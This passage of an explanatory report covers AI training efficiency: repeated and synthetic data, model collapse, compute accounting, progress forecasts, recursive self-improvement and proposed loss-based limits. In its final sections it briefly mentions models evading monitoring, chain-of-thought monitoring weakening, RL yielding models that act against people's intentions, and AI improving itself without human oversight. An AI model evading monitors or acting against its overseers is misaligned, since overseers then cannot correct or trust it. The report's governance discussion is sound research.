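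| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,600 |

In the formula, more repetition never hurts, but in some real runs with 44 passes the loss began to rise partway through. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding Python code to a limited supply of ordinary text could help about as much as doubling that supply, even on tests that involved no code.

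The constant of 15 may be far too high for large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that R* falls as models get larger and as they get more text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their formula gives an R* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, 2 for one with 3 billion and 0.6 for one with 70 billion. By this estimate, repeating text could never help the 70-billion-parameter model more than 60 percent more fresh text would. The estimate extrapolates to a model more than 100 times larger than any they trained, but it is a good reason not to assume that four passes over the same text are almost as useful as fresh text for the largest models.

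Fine-tuning seems to work differently. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, when models learn from long worked solutions, repeating the same examples helps more than adding new ones.

### Using spare compute to learn more from each page

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens of web text could get with unlimited compute. With the standard training recipe, extra passes over the data and extra parameters both helped at first and then caused overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

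Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking every parameter slightly at each update. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Their second remedy was to train an ensemble of models from different random starting points and average the predictions. They estimated the lowest loss each recipe could reach and how much more text the standard recipe would need to match that loss.

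| Recipe | Lowest loss | Text the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited ensemble of such models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. Among the models actually trained, the best single model did as well as the standard recipe does with 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five did as well as the recipe does with 3.75 times as much.

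The ensemble used a great deal of compute. Each of its five models had 1.4 billion parameters, and by the rule of thumb that Kim and colleagues used for ensembles, each would have gone through the text 16 times:

5 × 6 × 1.4 billion × 200 million × 16 ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Under DeepMind's rule, training on 200 million tokens would take about one 11,000th as much compute. Such methods yield very little improvement per FLOP and make sense only for a developer that can't get more text.

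An ensemble of models can write text to train a single model that takes little compute to run. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight small models write text, then trained one small model on a mixture of this text and the original. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. When a single small model wrote the text, a student of the same size still did better than its teacher. One theory is that the student combines what the teacher learned with the different things it learns from its own random starting point.

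They also continued training a Llama model on maths text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on 73 billion. Part of this gain came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, which alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

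The pretraining experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues predict that the savings will persist with more text, but Microsoft's 2026 base model trained on almost 20,000 times as much.

### Where the information in synthetic text comes from

Synthetic data comes in several forms, which get their useful information from different places.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Main source of new information |
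|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased pages | A human-written page and an instruction | The same content as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial, or questions and answers | Compute spent reorganising known text |
| Generated textbooks and problems | A topic, some keywords or a source document | New chapters or exercises | What the generator learned in its own training |
| Distillation | Questions, or no prompt at all | A teacher model's answers or other text | The teacher |
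| Checked solutions | Problems with a reliable test | The model's own solutions that pass | The checker |

Rephrasing is the hardest to explain, because rewriting a page can't add facts about the world unless the rewriter brings them from elsewhere. But it can make the existing facts easier to learn. Suppose a long page about a city mentions once that a bridge opened in 1932. A model trained on only this mention of the date may not answer correctly when asked how old the bridge is. A rewrite that includes this question and its answer adds no new fact, but it helps train the model to use the original one.

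In practice, the model that rewrites the text often adds knowledge of its own. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) returned to the problem of learning from 200 million tokens, this time using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write the synthetic text. With 32 rephrased versions of each page, a student with 300 million parameters reached a loss that would otherwise have required 1.48 times as much human text. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised this to 1.64 times. The best method kept the original page and inserted explanations of how each part follows from what came before, raising it to 1.80 times.

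The Llama model had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the gain could be distillation. Kim and colleagues think distillation isn't the whole explanation, because a student model five times larger gained even more from the same synthetic text. If the student were only catching up with its teacher, a stronger student should gain less.

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the rewriter's versions of it. The only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, which they used to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, training on the mixture gave better results than the best achieved with the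 original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 percent to 71 percent as compute grew eightfold.

This is good evidence that reorganising known text can help by itself, but the size of the benefit is less certain. The models in this test began to overfit after about three passes over the original text. In the 2025 experiments, strong weight decay had allowed 8 to 16 passes, so the benefit might be smaller against a better-tuned baseline.

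A generated textbook relies more on the generator's memory than a summary does, but much of its benefit may still come from condensing information. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) compared Cosmopedia, a public collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a large model, with plain summaries of web pages written by a smaller one. Models trained on half web text and half Cosmopedia averaged 47.1 percent on 14 tests, and those trained on half web text and half summaries averaged 46.7 percent. Repeating the web text gave 45.5 percent.

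Models can also write exercises from existing documents. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) introduced SynthLLM, a system that turns pretraining documents into maths data. According to Roberts and colleagues, the benefit of this data levelled off at about 300 billion synthetic tokens.

A model can write many attempts at a problem and train on the ones that pass a check. The new information comes from the results of the check, which reinforcement learning uses more directly. Developers can combine this method with reinforcement learning, as Microsoft AI did when it moved to newer base models.

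Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining, tried to remove machine-written pages from its 30 trillion tokens and did not distil other companies' models. It argues that abilities a model copies from another are harder to steer and less robust. Its model is competitive with others of its size, so synthetic pretraining text isn't essential at that scale. But Microsoft AI did not publish a comparison with a version trained on such text. By contrast, DatologyAI lists GPT-5, Grok and Kimi K2 among the models whose developers reported using text rephrased by models or benefiting from it.

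### Tests of training speed

Pratyush Maini and colleagues popularized rephrasing in 2024, when they used a fairly small model to rewrite web pages and reported that pretraining became about three times as fast. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, built BeyondWeb on the same idea, with a wider variety of styles and formats. Maini was also a lead researcher on that project.

DatologyAI trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. In the mixtures that included synthetic text, 40 percent of the tokens were synthetic. The model trained on BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's own synthetic dataset, matched the final score of a model trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, after only 23.2 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 2.7-fold against Nemotron-Synth, the strongest rival synthetic dataset DatologyAI tested.

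The larger figure includes the benefit of choosing better pages to rewrite. A separate experiment with smaller models isolates the effect of rewriting. Adding poor web pages to a set of good ones gave an average score of 45.6 percent, and adding rewritten versions of poor pages gave 48.6 percent. Rewriting the good pages themselves gave 49.2 percent.

Some kinds of synthetic text helped much less. Training on a model's continuations of half-finished web passages gave a result of 46.2 percent, only 0.7 points better than repeating the passages. Rewriting everything as questions and answers gave large early gains that levelled off. In a run of a trillion tokens, the advantage of every synthetic dataset except BeyondWeb eventually shrank. DatologyAI attributes this to a lack of variety, although it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

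Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested mixtures more systematically in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter model to write the synthetic text.

| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages alone | No faster |
| One third rephrased pages, two thirds web pages | The same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger budgets |
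| Textbooks alone | Clearly worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web pages | Better, but only after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web pages | Worse |

The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30 percent. Text from a model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion gave no further gain and sometimes gave worse results. DatologyAI found that the benefit of a larger model levelled off earlier, at around 3 billion parameters.

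The web pages in this comparison were unfiltered, which makes the 5- to 10-fold figure hard to apply to a leading company. Rewriting a messy page in clear English removes much of the junk that a good filter would. When Roberts and colleagues repeated part of their work with a different starting dataset, rewriting still helped, but less. They suspect that the gain shrinks as the quality of the original text rises.

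### Does rewriting still help large models?

Qin and colleagues predict that paraphrasing will stop working as models grow. By their formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrases of a dataset are worth about 70 percent as much as the original for a model with 600 million parameters, and 3 percent as much for one with 7 billion.

Roberts and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a 22-billion-parameter model, using the same small rewriter. They trained many smaller models with different shares of rewritten text and fitted a scaling law that includes the compute for rewriting. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to a predicted 32 percent at 10^22. They then trained four models at the larger budget, and the one with 32 percent had the lowest average loss, which was within 1.1 percent of the prediction. That model also predicted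 text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 test collections, though it was trained with a tenth of the compute.

Qin and colleagues tested their models on more text from the collection they had trained on, while Roberts and colleagues tested theirs on a wide range of text, some of it very unlike the educational web pages in their training data. In the Roberts study, one collection of computer code accounts for a third of the average improvement. The rewriter had trained on code and apparently passed on some of what it had learned. Rewriting made almost no difference on ordinary English web pages, where the result was 0.828 bits per byte with rewriting and 0.827 without it. A large part of the gain in this experiment therefore looks like distillation.

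Kang and colleagues' fitted curves also suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text, although they trained none with more than 3 billion parameters.

### Model collapse

When models train on text that earlier models wrote, rare material can disappear. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process, known as model collapse, in 2023 and 2024.

Suppose a collection of 100 documents includes two about a rare dialect. A model learns the proportions exactly and writes 100 new documents, each with a 2 percent chance of being about the dialect. The chance that none of them is about the dialect is 13 percent. If each later model trains only on the 100 documents the previous model wrote, the dialect can't return once it is lost. The chance that it has been lost rises to just over half after five rounds and about 70 percent after ten. Random sampling alone causes this loss, and real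 models add errors of their own.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse happens because each generation's text replaces the last, and that keeping the original data prevents it. In the example, each round would add 100 documents to the pile. The two original dialect documents would stay, so the dialect couldn't disappear. Its share of the pile would still drift at random, but by less each round as the pile grew. After five rounds of replacement, the expected squared error in that share is almost five times what it is after one. If documents are added instead, the error stays below two thirds of the error from one round of replacement, however many rounds there are.

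Later experiments mostly support the reply. In the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, the student trained on real text and synthetic text from a teacher of its own size outperformed that teacher. Kang and colleagues found no damage from rephrased text, although earlier work had suggested that as little as 1 percent synthetic data could cause collapse. Their mixtures containing synthetic textbooks did show some of the predicted harm. Rephrasing is probably safer because each new document is based on a human one, which keeps rare subjects in the data.

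Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic text, so the effects could still build up over several generations. Developers may also struggle to keep human text separate, since much of the newer web is machine-written. Roberts and colleagues used only pages collected before 2023 to reduce this problem.

### Counting all the compute

Most published speed-ups count only the final model's training. A full account also includes the compute for writing the synthetic text and for training the model that wrote it. Roberts and colleagues include the writing:

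total = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

N is the size of the new model, N_r is the size of the rewriter, D is the number of training tokens and R is the share of them that the rewriter wrote. The factor of 4 is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter to read each original token and 2 to write each new one.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a third of the training text. When the model being trained had 1 billion parameters, writing the text took more compute than the training, and counting it reduces the speed-up from 5- to 10-fold to about 2- to 4-fold. Counting the compute used for rewriting would reduce BeyondWeb's 7.7-fold gain only to about 6-fold, even if the rewriting model was as large as the 8-billion-parameter model trained on its text.

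Producing the training text takes a smaller share of the compute as the student model grows. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measured the chip time for a method that also trains its own generator. Producing the data took 26.7 percent of the total for a student with 400 million parameters and 19.2 percent for one with 1.1 billion. In the 22-billion-parameter run by Roberts and colleagues, rewriting took less than 2 percent of the compute.

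Training the model that writes the text can take far more compute than running it. In a hypothetical example, a student model with 10 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, to reach a given loss. With a mixture that is 30 percent rewritten text, it reaches the same loss after 400 billion tokens, a fivefold speed-up. The rewriter could be a small model with 3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, or a large one with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion, and the example assumes that both produce equally good text.

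| Compute included | Speed-up with the small rewriter | Speed-up with the large rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 5.0× | 5.0× |
| Also writing the text | 4.7× | 2.1× |
| Also training the rewriter, for one student | 1.5× | 0.02× |
| The same, with the rewriter's training shared by 1,000 students | 4.7× | 1.9× |

The method saves compute with the small rewriter even if it is used to train only one student. With the large rewriter, training a single student would take about 50 times as much compute as training it without synthetic text, and the method saves compute only if it is used to train more than about 100 students.

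The right row depends on the question. A developer that can download a free rewriter can use the second row, because someone else has already trained the rewriter. A measure of how much better the field has become at turning compute into capability has to include a share of that training. Otherwise, compute that has moved from the student to the teacher looks like a gain in efficiency. The problem is worst for distillation from a very strong model, where training the teacher usually takes much more compute than training the student.

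Checked solutions take extra compute to produce, because the model also has to write the attempts that fail. If one attempt in eight passes, generation takes about 16 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, compared with 6 to train on that token once. If harder problems lower the pass rate to one in 100, generation takes about 200 FLOP per parameter for each token kept.

Compute does not limit how much text the leading companies can rephrase. A rewriter with 8 billion parameters could supply 30 percent of the training text for a model with 300 billion active parameters while adding only about 0.5 percent to the pretraining compute. It is uncertain how much the rewritten text would help a model of that size, because the largest model in any of these experiments, trained by Roberts and colleagues, had only 22 billion parameters. Grok 4 took about 50,000 times as much compute to train as that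 model.

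## What the claim predicts about future progress

If capability depends on effective compute, a forecast needs a growth rate for physical compute, a growth rate for efficiency, and an assumption about how physical compute growth affects efficiency growth. Physical compute can't keep growing 5-fold a year indefinitely, and the hard part is predicting how efficiency growth will change when compute growth slows.

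### If compute growth slows

Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Five more years of 5-fold annual growth would bring the largest training run to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in mid-2030. Even if the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that run would use about 5 percent of the stock's yearly capacity, compared with less than 0.2 percent for Grok 4. The share would almost double every year, so training runs will eventually have to grow at about the same rate as the chip supply. This would slow their growth to about 2.2-fold a year, roughly half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale.

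The effect on progress depends on whether efficiency keeps growing at its past rate. The table shows the yearly growth of effective compute under three estimates of current efficiency growth.

| Efficiency growth now | Effective compute now | Only compute growth halves | Both growth rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 6.7× (70% of the old pace) | 3.9× (50%) |
| 6× | 30× | 13× (76%) | 5.5× (50%) |
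| 10× | 50× | 22× (79%) | 7.1× (50%) |

The best ECI score now rises by 14 points a year. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, it would rise by 10 or 11 points a year in the first case and 7 in the second.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the slowdown would come soon, because larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory four to five. Investors want to see the returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. Epoch estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. Adjusting for this moved its date for a trillion-dollar OpenAI cluster from around 2030, on the old trend, to 2035.

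Epoch expected growth in each company's total compute to slow first, while training runs could keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two as companies gave them a larger share. Early signs suggest the opposite. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4-fold a year through 2025, while Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026. This is weak evidence against the forecast because outsiders know little about recent runs, and Epoch expected most of the delay to come later.

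Epoch also warned that slower growth would leave researchers with fewer or smaller experiments, which would make better methods harder to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that experimental compute produces better methods and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After a period of adjustment, this gives

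growth of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ is how strongly progress responds to experimental compute and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the growth of experimental compute halves, so does the growth of efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the adjustment would be fairly quick, so the case in which efficiency keeps its old pace would not last long.

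In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028, and the 50 percent time horizon reaches a month of work in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would if the trend continued. This delay is longer because models have further to go, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

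Whitfill and colleagues checked the assumed link between training compute and time horizon by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, with a similar exponent in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the assumed link, but the comparison doesn't test the more controversial link between experiments and efficiency.

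The forecast also starts from a seven-month doubling time, which now looks too slow. METR later estimated that the time horizon of models since 2024 has doubled about every three months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, 5.1 doublings short of a month of work (about 167 hours). Even if the pace had halved at the end of 2025, to one doubling every six months, models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2028, earlier than the date Whitfill and colleagues gave for no slowdown.

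### If AI systems improve the conversion

Better AI could also speed up the research that makes AI more efficient. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. If this feedback became strong enough, progress could accelerate without more chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong it would have to be. They call the process a self-sustaining acceleration if progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. The condition is

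a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Here a is the effect of current efficiency on the rate at which researchers add to it, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. As ideas get harder to find, a falls further below 1, and AI's help with research has to make up the difference.

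Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available data that the condition holds if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest the gain is about 9 percent.

An example shows why it matters whether each ECI point raises researchers' productivity by 15 percent or 9 percent. The other numbers in it are invented. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds 3 ECI points but also makes ideas harder to find, so that researchers with unchanged productivity would raise efficiency only two thirds as fast as before. At 15 percent per point, their productivity rises 1.52-fold, which just makes up for the harder ideas. At 9 percent, it rises 1.30-fold, so each doubling slows progress to 86 percent of its previous pace.

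AI can still speed up research when the value is below 15 percent. At 9 percent per point, eight points double research productivity, and the ECI frontier gains that many in about seven months. But below 15 percent, the acceleration would fade if compute and the number of researchers stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues say that the 9 percent figure has been rising and that a self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon. They also warn that AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other valuable work.

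Two members of the team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, summarised the findings for METR (2026) in July. They listed ways the acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, experiments, and compute for training or running models. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these, and concluded that they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities." They called the calibration very loose and considered the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part. Whitfill's earlier slowdown forecast assumed there would be no such acceleration, so it doesn't contradict this conclusion.

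Evidence from inside the companies suggests the feedback is getting stronger. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), the share of two- to four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. The same article reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing at 1.9 times the historical rate, though there may be other explanations. Anthropic has said its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone have made each researcher more than twice as productive.

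Yet METR found no clear acceleration in public measures of algorithmic efficiency up to August 2026. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an analogy that could explain part of the difference, comparing an AI research agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. The robot saves a lot of work at first, but the total harvest still depends on people picking the high branches until a better robot can reach them. The analogy also fits METR's speedrun test, in which agents did better than people only on small budgets.

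Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki believes a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to make them.

### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

Researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and a company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many. This is the main objection to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving AI algorithms at a growing pace without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection using a standard formula from economics:

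Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of progress relative to today, K is compute, L is research labour, including AI labour, and ρ is how well one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, extra labour becomes less and less useful, and the speed approaches a ceiling. With compute fixed at its present level, the formula gives these speeds:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
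|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

None of these speeds account for ideas getting harder to find. A study of American manufacturing estimates this effect at −0.4, and Epoch AI has used that value to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15.

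Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a 100,000-fold change is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Forethought therefore suspects that a ceiling of about six is too low for unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers.

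Forethought also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size because the largest training runs grew faster than the chip supply.

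This answer is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past efficiency gains depended on growing scale, because a company with a fixed number of chips could not keep enlarging its training runs. Forethought also says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under its own formula, the results already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

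Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses it does now, the same increase would take five years.

AI systems that do research might also struggle to coordinate. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers would be limited by how well they can divide up a project and combine the results. If one step has to wait for another, adding more researchers doesn't shorten the wait.

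Better estimates of ρ would help, but there is little historical data to base them on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Four companies over eleven years provide at most 44 yearly observations, and compute and staff usually grew together, so their effects are hard to separate.

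In November 2025, Whitfill and Ho wrote for Epoch AI that the data and assumptions in this debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. A company could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare how much each team improves a training recipe. It could also repeat the test with varying numbers of AI agents. These experiments would measure ρ in AI research itself instead of relying on estimates from manufacturing, though they wouldn't show what happens with 100,000 times as much labour.

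### Compute, ideas or data

People who attribute AI progress mainly to compute, to new ideas or to data would make different forecasts from the same growth in chips.

| Main driver | If compute growth halves | If compute grows but nothing else improves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Progress slows by about half | Progress continues |
| New ideas | Progress depends on finding a new approach | Larger models of the present kind bring smaller and smaller gains |
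| Data and training tasks | Progress continues where good material is available | Progress stalls where it isn't |

In Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model, compute explains almost all progress, because experimental compute also produces better algorithms. This makes the model more robust than the simpler view that capability follows the size of the training run. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the training compute, which is hard to explain on the simpler view. But OpenAI's total research compute was growing at the time, so the result fits the slowdown model.

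That version explains the timing of recent progress less well. It relies on steady growth in both time horizons and compute from 2019 to 2025, but time horizons began to grow faster in late 2024, and there is no sign that compute growth sped up in proportion. A better explanation is the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a new method that initially needed little compute.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, puts more weight on such discoveries. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do, and he doubts that another 100-fold increase in scale would transform them.

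The success of reasoning models supports Sutskever's emphasis on ideas. But Cotra and Denain found that within months of the interview, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times as fast as before. Larger training runs were probably part of the reason. In November 2026, Anthropic's mathematicians and Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. As far as outsiders know, Claude is still a scaled-up and refined version of the kind of model Sutskever was describing. He may still be right about generalisation, since a model can do extraordinary mathematics and still need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

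The argument for data predates the current spending on it. Willison (2024) quoted an OpenAI researcher who had trained many generative models and found that nearly all models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point, given enough parameters and training time. On this view, architecture and optimizers are only ways of applying compute to the data. The claim is too strong for reinforcement learning, where Khatri and colleagues found that changing the training method could raise the highest score a model reached on the same problems.

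Data seems to explain where progress happens. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, the measures that showed faster progress drew heavily on subjects where programs can check the answers. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. If effective compute were a single quantity that raised all abilities together, Astra should have led in both. Differences in training data and tasks are the most likely reason it didn't.

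The strongest test would be a real slowdown in compute growth. If progress then slowed in every subject, including those with plenty of new training tasks, that would be evidence that compute matters more than data. If progress continued only in the subjects where companies kept adding tasks, that would be evidence that data matters more.

### Why a limit on compute goes out of date

Governments have often used training compute to identify the most capable models for regulation. Caputo (2025) observes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were largely based on the assumption that greater capability would come from larger pretraining runs. But developers were already turning to reasoning at inference time.

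Better training methods cause the same problem even without longer reasoning. Suppose a government sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP because models above it are dangerous. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a developer can build an equally capable model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. At 10-fold a year, it needs only 10^24. For developers who are catching up, MIRI's median of 16-fold a year gives 4 × 10^23. To keep the limit at the same level of capability, the government would have to lower it every year by a factor that nobody can measure well.

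Unlike a limit on each training run, a limit on a company's total compute would also slow the growth of efficiency if experiments are the main source of better methods. But if AI labour can largely replace experiments, this advantage would shrink just as progress became most dangerous.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

One reason to limit loss instead of compute is that a loss limit applies to the result, so it doesn't have to be lowered each time pretraining becomes more efficient. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

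Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" in November 2026. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Pachocki expects this monitoring to get worse as models improve. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models between 0.68 and 0.70, where he expects new abilities, and to test each other's safety arguments before using them.

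There may be little time to agree on the first limit. OpenAI already has a model at 0.76. If its loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, OpenAI will reach that range in about five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take around three years.

Companies would also need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. This lowers its loss per token, so a limit on loss that didn't adjust for the difference would affect Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't difficult.

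The problems Jared Kaplan raises are harder to fix. According to 凤凰网, he points out that a limit on loss could stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. In Ivanov's open-weight sample, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as frontier capability, so a loss limit alone could leave a lot of progress unrestricted.

He also thinks that if a loss limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning (RL), which he believes is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

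Companies could also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes in summarising Anthropic's response. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call the build-up of unused improvements an overhang. Suppose a limit holds for a year while efficiency grows 6-fold and a company's chips grow 2.5-fold. When the limit ends, the company can train its next model with 15 times as much effective compute. By the corrected DeepMind formula, that would remove 38 percent of the reducible loss in a single step. Someone could also steal the unused methods during the limit and use them in a country or company that hadn't accepted it.

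Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first, and that a limit might be permanent or loosen gradually. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods and have an independent body judge whether companies comply. Auditors would need access to training code and data, because a company could raise a model's measured loss without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues think that even with these measures, further training may be enough to turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher.

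Zach Stein-Perlman prefers limiting the compute that companies use to limiting finished models, because a limit on finished models allows research to continue. Larsen and colleagues observe that limiting compute also creates an overhang, since a company could switch the chips back to AI research once the limit ended.

Kaplan thinks the aim should be to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He wants companies to track loss along with how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also need that last measure to tell whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips. They have asked companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.
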